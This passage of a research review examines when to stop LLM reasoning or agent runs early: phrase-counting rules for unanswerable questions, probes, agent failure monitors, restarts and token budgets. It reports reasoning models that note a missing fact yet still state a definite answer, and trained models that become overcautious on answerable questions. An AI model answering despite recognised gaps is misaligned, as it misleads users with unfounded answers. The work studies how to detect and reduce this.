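where α is the largest acceptable chance of stopping a well-posed question, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 200 calibration responses and α = 0.05, k is 191. If a new well-posed question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its highest density is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The rule stops the response only if it lands in the top ten places, so the chance of a false stop is at most 10/201, or just under 5 percent.

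This limit holds for any number of calibration responses and makes no assumption about how the phrases are distributed. It also covers every check made during the response, because it uses the highest density. Davidov and colleagues used each attempt's lowest estimate for the same reason. With fewer than 19 calibration responses and a 5 percent limit, k is larger than n, and the rule never stops anything. The limit does not apply if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set.

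**The renewal rule.** A renewal process is a series of events with independent gaps that all follow the same distribution. The second rule treats the phrases as such events. From the calibration responses, it takes the mean gap μ and the standard deviation σ of the gaps. If N_t is the number of phrases in the first t tokens, the test statistic is

Z_t = (N_t − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

The numerator is how many more phrases appear than ordinary reasoning would contain, and the denominator is the typical random variation in that number. For a long response to a well-posed question, Z_t roughly follows a standard normal distribution.

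Suppose μ and σ are both 200 tokens. The expected number of phrases is then t/200, and the variance is also t/200. If the rule allows for four checks and an overall false-stop rate of 5 percent, each check gets a rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/4), or about 1.3 percent, and the rule stops when Z_t exceeds 2.23. A response to the egg question might give these counts:

| Tokens | Phrases expected | Phrases found | Z_t | Phrases per 1,000 tokens |
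|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.25 | 3 | 1.57 | 12 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 7 | 2.85 | 14 |

The renewal rule continues at token 250 and stops at token 500, as does the Maxwise rule if its threshold is 13 phrases per 1,000 tokens. But only the renewal rule adjusts for text length. Twelve phrases in 1,000 tokens would give a Z_t of 3.13, twice the value for three phrases in 250 tokens, although the density is the same. This difference may be why the Maxwise rule stopped generation on noticeably more well-posed questions when Xie and colleagues checked every 100 tokens.

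The renewal rule has no guarantee like the Maxwise rule's. The normal distribution is accurate only for long responses, and the gaps between phrases in real text are not independent. The correction for repeated checks is also based on a response of median length, so longer responses get more checks than it allows for. Xie and colleagues describe the theory as a working approximation.

### Where the counts work and where they fail

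The experiments used twelve open-weight reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues calibrated both rules on 200 complete GSM8K problems with a 5 percent limit, then applied them unchanged to other questions. The table gives averages over the twelve models, with the renewal rule first and the Maxwise rule second.

| Questions | Well-posed questions stopped | Unanswerable questions stopped | Tokens saved on unanswerable questions |
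|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC (GSM8K with a key quantity removed) | 4% / 5% | 70% / 71% | 61% / 63% |
| UMWP (short arithmetic problems) | 3% / 6% | 47% / 49% | 38% / 41% |
| MiP (competition problems with a missing premise) | 1% / 3% | 71% / 73% | 63% / 68% |
| MMLU mathematics | 1% / 3% | 66% / 75% | 59% / 70% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1% / 3% | 25% / 32% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without mathematics | 5% / 6% | 25% / 31% | – |

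Without intervention, the models abstained on at most 9 percent of the unanswerable questions in any of the four mathematics sets. A simple length limit, calibrated in the same way, was much less reliable. It stopped 9 percent of the unanswerable UMWP questions, and on MiP it also stopped 21 percent of the well-posed ones.

Among the mathematics sets, the rules did worst on UMWP, where many responses end before the first check at token 250. They did even worse on science questions, partly because deleting the background does not always make a science question unanswerable. GPT-5.4 Pro judged that 7 of 50 shortened GPQA questions still had an answer. But excluding those seven raised the share of stopped questions only from 24 to 28 percent for the renewal rule, and from 31 to 36 percent for the Maxwise rule.

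The choice of phrases may matter more, since they came from school mathematics. When Xie and colleagues took the phrases from GPQA instead, the renewal rule stopped 34 percent of the unanswerable questions from Humanity's Last Exam, up from 25 percent, and 8 percent of the well-posed ones, up from 5 percent.

Even a low false-stop rate can make many of the stops mistaken if unanswerable questions are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 science questions are unanswerable. At its GPQA rates, the Maxwise rule would stop about 16 of the 50 unanswerable questions and 24 of the 950 well-posed ones. At its MMLU rates, it would stop about 38 unanswerable questions and 25 well-posed ones. Some of these false stops might do no harm, because the model would have got the question wrong anyway, but Xie and colleagues count every stop on a well-posed question as an error.

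### What the question alone gives away

Xie and colleagues compared their rules with two cautionary prompts, the length limit, two measures based on token probabilities, and a probe that reads hidden states during the reasoning, but not with a classifier that sees only the question. Their results therefore don't show that the reasoning is needed to detect an unanswerable question. In the MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam sets, the unanswerable versions contain only the end of the original question, so a program that counted words might detect many of them.

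Prompt-only probes can detect missing information even when the wording offers few clues. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. One of their datasets, SUM, pairs each mathematics problem with a slightly edited, unanswerable version. A TF-IDF classifier failed completely on these pairs. But linear probes on the last prompt token, trained on either SUM or UMWP and tested on the other, reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97.

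Predictions from the prompt can be roughly compared with predictions from the full reasoning for one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on hidden states from the model's reasoning. Its predictions, averaged over the whole reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.91 on SUM and 0.93 on UMWP. For the same model, Kamiński and colleagues got 0.87 and 0.95 from the prompt alone. The reasoning probe was trained on 2,000 pairs of SUM questions and none from UMWP, while the prompt-only probes were trained on a few hundred questions from each set. Still, these results give no sign that the reasoning adds much.

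Liu and colleagues found that their probe became steadily more accurate as the reasoning went on. In most of the five models they tested, it classified more than 80 percent of questions correctly by the end. But the probe learned from tokens throughout the reasoning and averaged its predictions over all the tokens so far, so it may have been poorly suited to the first few. A probe trained specifically to predict from the prompt might have been more accurate at the start.

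The threshold of a prompt-only probe may not suit new kinds of question. Kamiński and colleagues trained one on some kinds of question and used it to decide when models should abstain on another kind. The probe made two of the four models abstain on almost every mathematics question but never on questions about a passage of text. All four models behaved correctly more often with the probe than with no intervention, but a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary beat the probe by 5 to 9 percentage points.

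The reasoning probe in the experiments by Xie and colleagues had the same weakness. Although they calibrated it to stop 5 percent of well-posed questions, it stopped 31 to 44 percent of them on MiP and MMLU. It also stopped 87 to 98 percent of the unanswerable ones, so its signal was informative but its threshold was badly placed. For the same models, the phrase-counting rules stopped at most about 6 percent of the well-posed questions. The main advantage of counting phrases may therefore be that a threshold set on one kind of question still works on another.

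### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model can write that a fact is missing and then give a definite answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often two reasoning models did this when given incomplete questions, mostly in mathematics but also in history, science and medical diagnosis. For each response, one language-model judge decided whether the model had detected the missing information, and another decided whether it had abstained. Five people labelled 300 responses for each decision, and the judges agreed with them about 96 percent of the time.

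| Model | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Noticed but answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% | 31.8% |

When the models detected a gap, they still answered about 60 percent of the time. The last column is based on the assumption that the models detected a gap before every abstention, which was true of all 200 abstentions that people checked.

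An outside monitor could abstain when a response mentions a gap but the model answers anyway. If it caught every such case, the DeepSeek model's abstention rate on these questions would rise from 18.6 to 45.3 percent, with no change to the model. A monitor that reads only the text would still miss the other half, where the response never mentions a gap. A probe on hidden states might catch some of those.

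The 45.3 percent is an upper limit for such a monitor, because Gu and colleagues measured recognition only on incomplete questions. If models often express the same doubts about complete questions, the monitor has to ignore some genuine recognitions to avoid stopping on those. The judge also read whole responses, so we can't tell from the figures how early the recognition came. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models often identify a missing premise early but keep reasoning without settling on that judgment, and write two to four times as many tokens as usual. Stopping at the first clear recognition could therefore save a lot of computation.

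### What to do after the stop

Once the monitor detects a gap, it should do more than make the model answer immediately. When Liu and colleagues forced an immediate answer from Qwen3-8B on SUM without further instructions, the share of unanswerable questions with an invented answer rose from 17 to 30 percent. Adding an instruction not to assume missing facts and to reply "I don't know" if necessary lowered the share to 12 percent. With this combination, the abstention rate on unanswerable SUM questions rose from 17 to 61 percent for the weakest of the five models and from 54 to 78 percent for the strongest. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by at most 2.5 percentage points.

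Training can make a model recognize an unanswerable question earlier, at the start of its response. Gu and colleagues trained their two models to check first whether the question contains enough information, and to abstain immediately if it does not. After this training, the DeepSeek model noticed 88.7 percent of the gaps and abstained on 88.5 percent of the incomplete questions. Its average response to these questions shrank from 2,606 tokens to 349, so it had not needed long reasoning to find what was missing. But it also became too cautious, answering 92 percent of the well-posed questions instead of all of them, and its accuracy fell from 91.8 to 86.8 percent.

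The best fallback for an unanswerable question also differs from the best one for a hard question. A stronger model can solve a problem that was too difficult for a weaker one, but it cannot work out how many eggs the ducks laid if the question omits the number. The user may be able to supply it. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trains models to ask for the missing fact, give an answer that depends on a stated assumption, or abstain.

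Asking the user for missing information did not reliably improve results when Kamiński and colleagues tested it in 423 simulated conversations. The user revealed a task one piece at a time and could answer questions. A probe decided when the model should ask, and 74 to 88 percent of its requests came while information was still missing. Using the probe clearly raised the final success rate in two of four models and lowered it in one, compared with no intervention. Perfect timing would have added at most 8 percentage points to the probe's results. Failing to notice missing information did little harm in these conversations, because the models usually corrected a premature answer once the user supplied the remaining facts.

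## When stopping pays: agents, restarts and the choice of tasks

A software agent is a language model that works in turns. In each turn it reads a file, runs a command or edits code, then sees the result and decides what to do next. Long runs are expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) quotes costs of $715 to $935 for running one frontier model once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

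Stopping a run that is going to fail frees tokens for another attempt or another task, so the benefit depends on how useful the tokens are there. Monitors for agents save tokens, but much of what they detect seems to be task difficulty. A system can use that information with fewer tokens if it chooses the right tasks before starting.

### Lost successes against saved tokens

Suppose a monitor stops a share F of the runs that would have succeeded and saves a share s of all tokens. The number of tasks solved per token then changes by a factor of

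(1 − F) / (1 − s)

A monitor increases the number of tasks solved per token exactly when the fraction of tokens it saves, s, is greater than the fraction of successes it loses, F. If it loses 5 percent of the successes and saves 20 percent of the tokens, the agent solves 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, times as many tasks per token. This calculation assumes that more tasks of the same kind are waiting and that a failed run has no downside except the tokens it uses.

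A monitor can meet this condition even if it detects only difficulty. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* describes a toy world in which half the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.9, and half are hard, with a success rate of 0.1. An agent that attempts everything solves 50 tasks in 100 runs. If a monitor recognises every hard task a fifth of the way through and stops the run, the agent solves 45 tasks with the tokens of 60 full runs, which is 50 percent more per token than attempting everything. A system that recognises hard tasks before starting and attempts only easy ones solves 90 tasks in 100 runs, which is 80 percent more. With equally good information about difficulty, choosing tasks therefore solves more per token than stopping runs. Stopping can do better only if the run provides information that the system could not have had at the start.

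### What a run reveals about its own outcome

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues collected public records of the same agent attempting the same task several times. Their within-task AUROC is the within-question AUROC applied to agents.

| Source of the runs | Models | Runs | Tasks | Early within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | Three Llama-3 models, 8 to 405 billion parameters | 80,036 | 3,591 | 0.52 at turn 2, 0.54 at turn 5 |
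| OpenHands (coding) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 0.49 to 0.50, turns 2 to 20 |
| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| SWE-bench runs with hidden states | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10,000 | 500 | 0.51 on average |

Among the 63,657 SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 at the first turn to 0.598 at the tenth. Because the comparison uses the same runs throughout, the rise cannot come from short runs dropping out. In the OpenHands runs, it did not rise up to turn 20. The two analyses used different features, but rerunning the SWE-agent analysis with the OpenHands features changed its results by at most 0.035.

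More specialised predictors did little better. A ranker trained on pairs of runs at the same task reached 0.547 on the SWE-agent runs at turn 5. Linear probes on hidden states averaged 0.509 for the Qwen model and 0.513 for Laguna. The Laguna result makes a value of 0.554 or higher unlikely, but it does not rule out a weak signal such as 0.53.

On LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also measured how much a run adds to a record of past attempts. A predictor using only the same model's failure rate in its other attempts at the task, usually two, had a pooled AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.726 for one using only the full current run. Combining the two gave 0.923.

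The mean squared error of the predicted probabilities measures this last gain better than pooled AUROC does, and it stayed at 0.103 when the researchers added the current run to the history. About 30 percent of the variance in outcomes came from differences between attempts at the same task, so a predictor that used the run well would have had much room to reduce the error.

Failures were also harder to predict in more capable models. Across the 17 models, the correlation between capability and within-task AUROC was −0.66. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and about chance for the two strongest (0.444 and 0.490). The per-model figures are imprecise because the whole set contains only about 1,000 pairs of a success and a failure on the same task, or about 60 per model. The pattern was weaker in the much larger SWE-agent set, where the AUROC at turn 10 was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter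 Llama model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one.

A plausible explanation is that weak agents fail visibly, by repeating commands or hitting the same error, while strong agents more often produce a tidy but wrong solution. The models also differ in other ways, so the correlation does not establish that greater capability makes failures harder to detect. If the pattern holds, though, monitors developed on small models will work less well on the strongest current ones.

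### Choosing tasks against aborting runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues next replayed recorded runs to measure how many tasks an agent could solve with a fixed number of tokens. Whenever a policy chose a task, the replay drew one of the recorded runs at random, subtracted its tokens from the budget and used its outcome, removing the task from the pool if it was solved.

The simplest policy, round-robin, attempted the tasks in turn. A second policy ranked them by expected successes per token, using a different model's success rates on the same tasks. With the Qwen model and a budget of 2 million tokens, round-robin solved 53 tasks and the second policy solved 167. A policy that used the Qwen model's own success rates solved 173, so the second policy left little room for improvement.

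They tested aborting on the Laguna runs with their rebuilt version of Automata, a monitor that assessed each run at turn 5. They chose its thresholds on 250 tasks and tested it on another 250. Without a good choice of tasks, aborting solved no more tasks than round-robin and 17 to 49 fewer than a policy that chose tasks by expected success. Adding the monitor to that policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, depending on the budget, but none of these differences was clearly distinct from zero.

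The researchers simulated monitors with chosen within-task AUROCs to find out how good a monitor must be for aborting at turn 5 to help. The required AUROC was about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. It rose to between 0.90 and 1 if the monitor made more of its errors on hard tasks. The real early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55.

The requirement is probably so high because a good choice of tasks leaves few failures to catch. With a small budget, the system spends its tokens on tasks that it nearly always solves. With a larger budget, it runs out of those and moves on to tasks where more runs fail, so a monitor has more failures to catch. The OpenHands runs fit this explanation, because even a perfect monitor began to help only when the budget was 25 million tokens.

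The replay probably overstates the benefit of choosing tasks. Every policy that took cost into account knew each task's average cost from the recorded runs, and the ranking used another model's record on the same tasks. Neither would be available for a new task. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure from just the issue's text and the name of the code repository, the pooled AUROC was only about 0.6. On the OpenHands tasks, starting with another model's success rates led to 46 solved tasks, fewer than the 52 or 53 solved when starting with no information.

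### Monitors that do save tokens

Other papers also report large savings from stopping agents early. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to predict whether a run would fail, given the issue and the agent's last eight steps. The model also learned to predict how many of the issue's failing tests the agent's code would pass at that point. Its training included pairs of successful and failed runs on the same issue, which should push it towards signs specific to the run.

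The monitor raises no alarm in the first 20 steps of a run, which can last up to 100. With the threshold set to stop about 5 percent of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 14.6 to 20.4 percent of all tokens across four agent models. The monitor was trained only on runs by one of these models, Qwen3.6-27B. The others included Google's Gemini 3 Flash, whose internals are not public.

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used linear probes on the hidden states of three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The models played a text-based crafting game, TextCraft, or shopped in a simulated online store, WebShop. After each of the first six rounds, a separate probe could stop the run. The researchers searched for the combination of thresholds that saved the most tokens while keeping 90 percent of the successful runs. The best savings were 60.2 percent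 on TextCraft and 54.9 percent on WebShop.

The table applies the formula for tasks solved per token to some of these results. The "step count" rows show a control by Wang and colleagues that stops runs based only on how long they have lasted.

| Monitor | Agent model | Successes lost (target) | Tokens saved | Change in tasks solved per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-Fast | Qwen3.6-27B | 5% | 20.4% | +19% |
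| Step count | Qwen3.6-27B | 5% | 11.4% | +7% |
| Fail-Fast | Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 49.0% | +47% |
| Step count | Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 33.7% | +13% |
| Hidden-state probes, TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 10% | 60.2% | +126% |
| Hidden-state probes, WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 24.7% | +20% |

On this measure, every monitor gives a net gain, and losing more successes can be worthwhile. But the comparison is with an agent that attempts every task and finishes every run, so the rows don't show how much the system would have gained by skipping the hard tasks at the start.

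An ablation of Fail-Fast gives some indication of how much the agent's behaviour adds to the prediction. At the 5 percent setting, the full monitor caught 30.5 percent of the failing runs. It caught 26.3 percent without the issue's text, and 22.8 percent without the agent's recent steps, when it had only the issue's text and the length of the run. The recent steps therefore helped, but the monitor caught about three quarters as many failing runs without them.

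It is less clear whether the probes in *Doomed from the Start* monitor the run or just recognise hard tasks. On TextCraft, the AUROC for Qwen-2.5-7B was already 0.86 after the first round, when the agent had hardly acted. Ruan and colleagues kept each task out of the training data when scoring its runs, so the probe could not have memorised the tasks, but it could have learned to recognise hard ones. They computed the AUROC over all tasks together and did not test a probe on the prompt alone. The data contain eight attempts at every TextCraft task, so testing the probe on attempts at the same task would need no new runs. On WebShop, the probe for the 1.7-billion-parameter model looked more like a monitor, because its AUROC rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third.

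Ruan and colleagues do provide a clear guarantee on lost successes. They freeze the thresholds, then check them on a new set of runs. If n successful runs all survive the monitor, the true survival rate ρ could still be below 1, but the chance of seeing no losses is then ρⁿ. Ruling out every rate that makes this chance less than 5 percent leaves

ρ ≥ 0.05^(1/n)

With 114 successful runs, the strongest guarantee an operator can give is to keep 97.4 percent of successes. Guaranteeing 99 percent takes 299 successful runs, even if the monitor never makes a mistake.

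An agent can also decide when to give up. *BAGEN* (2026) stopped a run as soon as the model predicted that the task was impossible within its budget. This saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. As a share of the tokens in all runs, the saving is smaller.

### Late alarms and different goals

Much of the apparent conflict comes from timing, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues themselves suggest. The monitor in their replay acted at turn 5, when they found almost no information about the run, while Fail-Fast waits for 20 steps. In their SWE-agent data, the within-task AUROC reached 0.653 by turn 20 among the runs still going. That is well below the 0.84 that aborting needed in the replay, but the replay compared aborting with an agent that already chooses its tasks well, whereas Fail-Fast only had to beat an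 agent that always finishes.

*EarlyEval* instead aims to score agents on a benchmark in fewer steps. Its system stops a run when it is confident that the agent will succeed or fail, and records that prediction as the result. In one 45-step run, the agent made the correct one-line fix at step 23 and spent the rest of the run testing it. A user would want those tests, but they aren't needed to score the run.

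Across three benchmarks, the method removed 13 to 26 percent of the agents' steps, and 89 to 97 percent of its predictions were correct. On SWE-bench Verified, stopping runs that were predicted to succeed accounted for 10.6 percentage points of the 26 percent saving. Agents' scores changed by an average of only 1.1 percentage points, partly because wrongly predicted successes and wrongly predicted failures offset each other in the total score.

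Predictors can legitimately use information about task difficulty for this purpose. Shi and colleagues trained theirs on other agents' runs at the same tasks and, where available, gave them the reference solution. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied the released features to OpenHands runs on new tasks, the pooled AUROC reached 0.72 before the agent had done anything. The within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52 after the first step and still below 0.58 at the end. A predictor with these scores could help rank agents, but it would be of almost no use for deciding which of two runs at the same task to stop.

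The replay counts tasks solved per token and gives no credit for withholding a wrong answer, so 0.84 is not the accuracy a monitor needs to make abstaining worthwhile. In Fail-Fast, Qwen3.6-27B solves 66.6 percent of its issues. At the 5 percent setting, the monitor stops 13.4 percent of the runs, about a quarter of which would have succeeded. Abstaining on all the stopped runs raises selective accuracy to 73.2 percent. This is worthwhile if the fallback value is above about 0.24, even before counting the saved tokens. A person who has to review every patch might accept that trade, whether the monitor detected bad runs or only hard issues.

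### When an alarm leads to an intervention

A system can also respond to an alarm by trying to rescue the run, but this can do harm even when the monitor is accurate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's context. On HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, every version of this intervention cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64 percent to below 39 percent. On the harder assistant tasks in GAIA, the model's success rate fell from 47 percent to 17 percent or less.

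Let p be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of would-be successes that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive only if p > d / (r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had r ≈ 0.12 and d ≈ 0.56. At those values, an intervention should help only if more than 82 percent of runs fail. About 89 percent failed, and the largest statistically clear gain in the full test was 2.8 percentage points.

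The critic's accuracy had little effect on the outcome. For the Qwen model on HotPotQA, the success rate was 57 percent without intervention, 51 percent with the critic, and 49 percent with equally frequent random interventions. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded almost at once. The AUROC of 0.94 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the 1,372 test examples are steps from only 21 tasks.

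### Restarting after an alarm

Restarting is a cleaner intervention, since a new run starts without the earlier run's mistakes. It helps only if the failure was bad luck. In the toy world, 90 percent of failures occur on hard tasks, where another attempt succeeds only 10 percent of the time. Real agents do sometimes fail through bad luck. In repeated runs by two older Llama models, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* attributes 42 percent of the variation in outcomes to differences between runs by the same model on the same issue. But a monitor that mostly detects difficulty will mostly flag failures on hard tasks, which a restart is unlikely to fix.

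In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, the monitor at its looser 25 percent setting stops about 388 of every 1,000 runs by Qwen3.6-27B. Of these, 228 would have failed and 160 would have succeeded. The table shows what happens to these runs under two kinds of restart. A cold restart begins from nothing, while the other kind offers the new run the old run's code edits to inspect, apply or ignore.

| After the alarm | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Net change | Extra tokens |
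|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold restart | 46 of 228 | 44 of 160 | +2 | 18% |
| Restart with the old edits on offer | 66 of 228 | 14 of 160 | +52 | 44% |

After a cold restart, 162 of the 388 runs succeed, compared with 160 that would have succeeded without interruption. If the alarms had picked out runs that were going unusually badly, fresh attempts at the same issues should have done clearly better. For this model, the alarms therefore seem to have detected little beyond the difficulty of the issues. At the 10 percent setting, cold restarts raised the success rate of a weaker 9-billion-parameter model by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for Qwen3.6-27B. This fits the finding that weaker agents' failures are easier to recognise, though with 100 test issues the difference could be due to chance.

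The formula by Vasudev and colleagues shows why the edits matter so much. A cold restart helps only if more than 58 percent of the stopped runs would have failed. The actual share was 59 percent, so a cold restart barely helps. With the edits available, the required share falls to 23 percent, mainly because a run stopped by mistake can recover its work.

This raises the success rate from 66.6 to 71.8 percent, but the agent uses 44 percent more tokens, so it solves about a quarter fewer issues per token. The same tokens might achieve more if used differently. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that on HotPotQA, intervening only in runs that would fail, with perfect foresight, would add 4 to 8 percentage points, while running the agent twice and always picking the better result would add 7 to 11.

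Most of the gain from switching to a different model after a failure likewise comes from having a second attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* found that sending every failed issue to one fixed second model would add 6.9 percentage points, if the system could recognise every failure. Choosing the most promising model for each issue in advance added 0.4 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

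### What a long prefix is worth

Bulut directly measured how much a system loses by discarding a partial answer. The experiment used the two small models, Gemma and Ministral, and the 89 MATH problems from the test of early signals, giving 178 problem-model pairs. Bulut cut each attempt at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens and sampled four continuations from each point, with up to 1,024 more reasoning tokens. Bulut then compared these continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens, counting the prefix.

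A prefix counted as having value that a restart could not match if it met three conditions. At least three quarters of its continuations had to succeed, their success rate had to be at least 50 percentage points above that of fresh attempts, and fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens had to succeed less than three quarters of the time. Only one of the 178 combinations had such a prefix. But in 84 of the others the model never reached a reliable prefix, and in 43 it could solve the problem almost from the first tokens, so only about 50 combinations could have revealed a prefix that met the conditions.

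Long prefixes still saved a lot of computation. Bulut examined 13 problems on which Ministral's continuations became reliable only at the last cut. For nine of them, the matching budget fell within the range of the restart tests, and continuing beat restarting on all nine, by a median of 31 percentage points. Yet restarts with the largest budget, 8,192 tokens, succeeded at least three quarters of the time on 11 of the 13 problems, so the prefix mostly saved computation on problems the model could also solve without it.

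This comparison understates the case for continuing when a monitor is partway through an attempt, because the tokens in the prefix have already been used. After a prefix of 4,096 tokens, continuing takes at most another 1,024 reasoning tokens, while the fresh attempt in the comparison gets 5,120. But Bulut selected these 13 prefixes because their continuations usually succeeded, so the results measure how much is lost when a false alarm stops a good attempt. They are not evidence that a failing attempt should get more tokens.

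The harm from a false alarm also depends on the model. On problems that were not solvable almost immediately, the share that Ministral could reliably solve from scratch rose from 0 to 79 percent as the budget grew from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. If a monitor discards a good prefix, Ministral can usually still solve the problem by starting over, but it needs enough tokens for a full attempt. Gemma's share stayed at 10 to 12 percent at every budget. When Gemma is failing on such a problem, a restart is unlikely to help, and the tokens would be better spent on a different problem or a stronger model.

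For a system that wants to solve as many tasks as possible with its tokens, the earlier stopping rule with a price on tokens takes a simple form. Abstaining itself earns nothing, and the price of a token is what it would earn elsewhere. If the current attempt has a chance V of success and still needs m tokens, while the best alternative, such as a fresh attempt or a new task, has a success rate p and an average length L, stopping is worthwhile when

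V < p × m / L

Suppose the alternative succeeds 60 percent of the time and takes 50,000 tokens. An attempt that needs another 40,000 tokens should be stopped if its chance of success is below 48 percent. If it needs only 10,000 more, the threshold falls to 12 percent.

A late alarm is therefore most useful when the failing run would otherwise continue for many more steps. The clearest example is an agent that loops until it reaches a step limit, which helps to explain how Fail-Fast can go 20 steps without raising an alarm and still save a fifth of the tokens.
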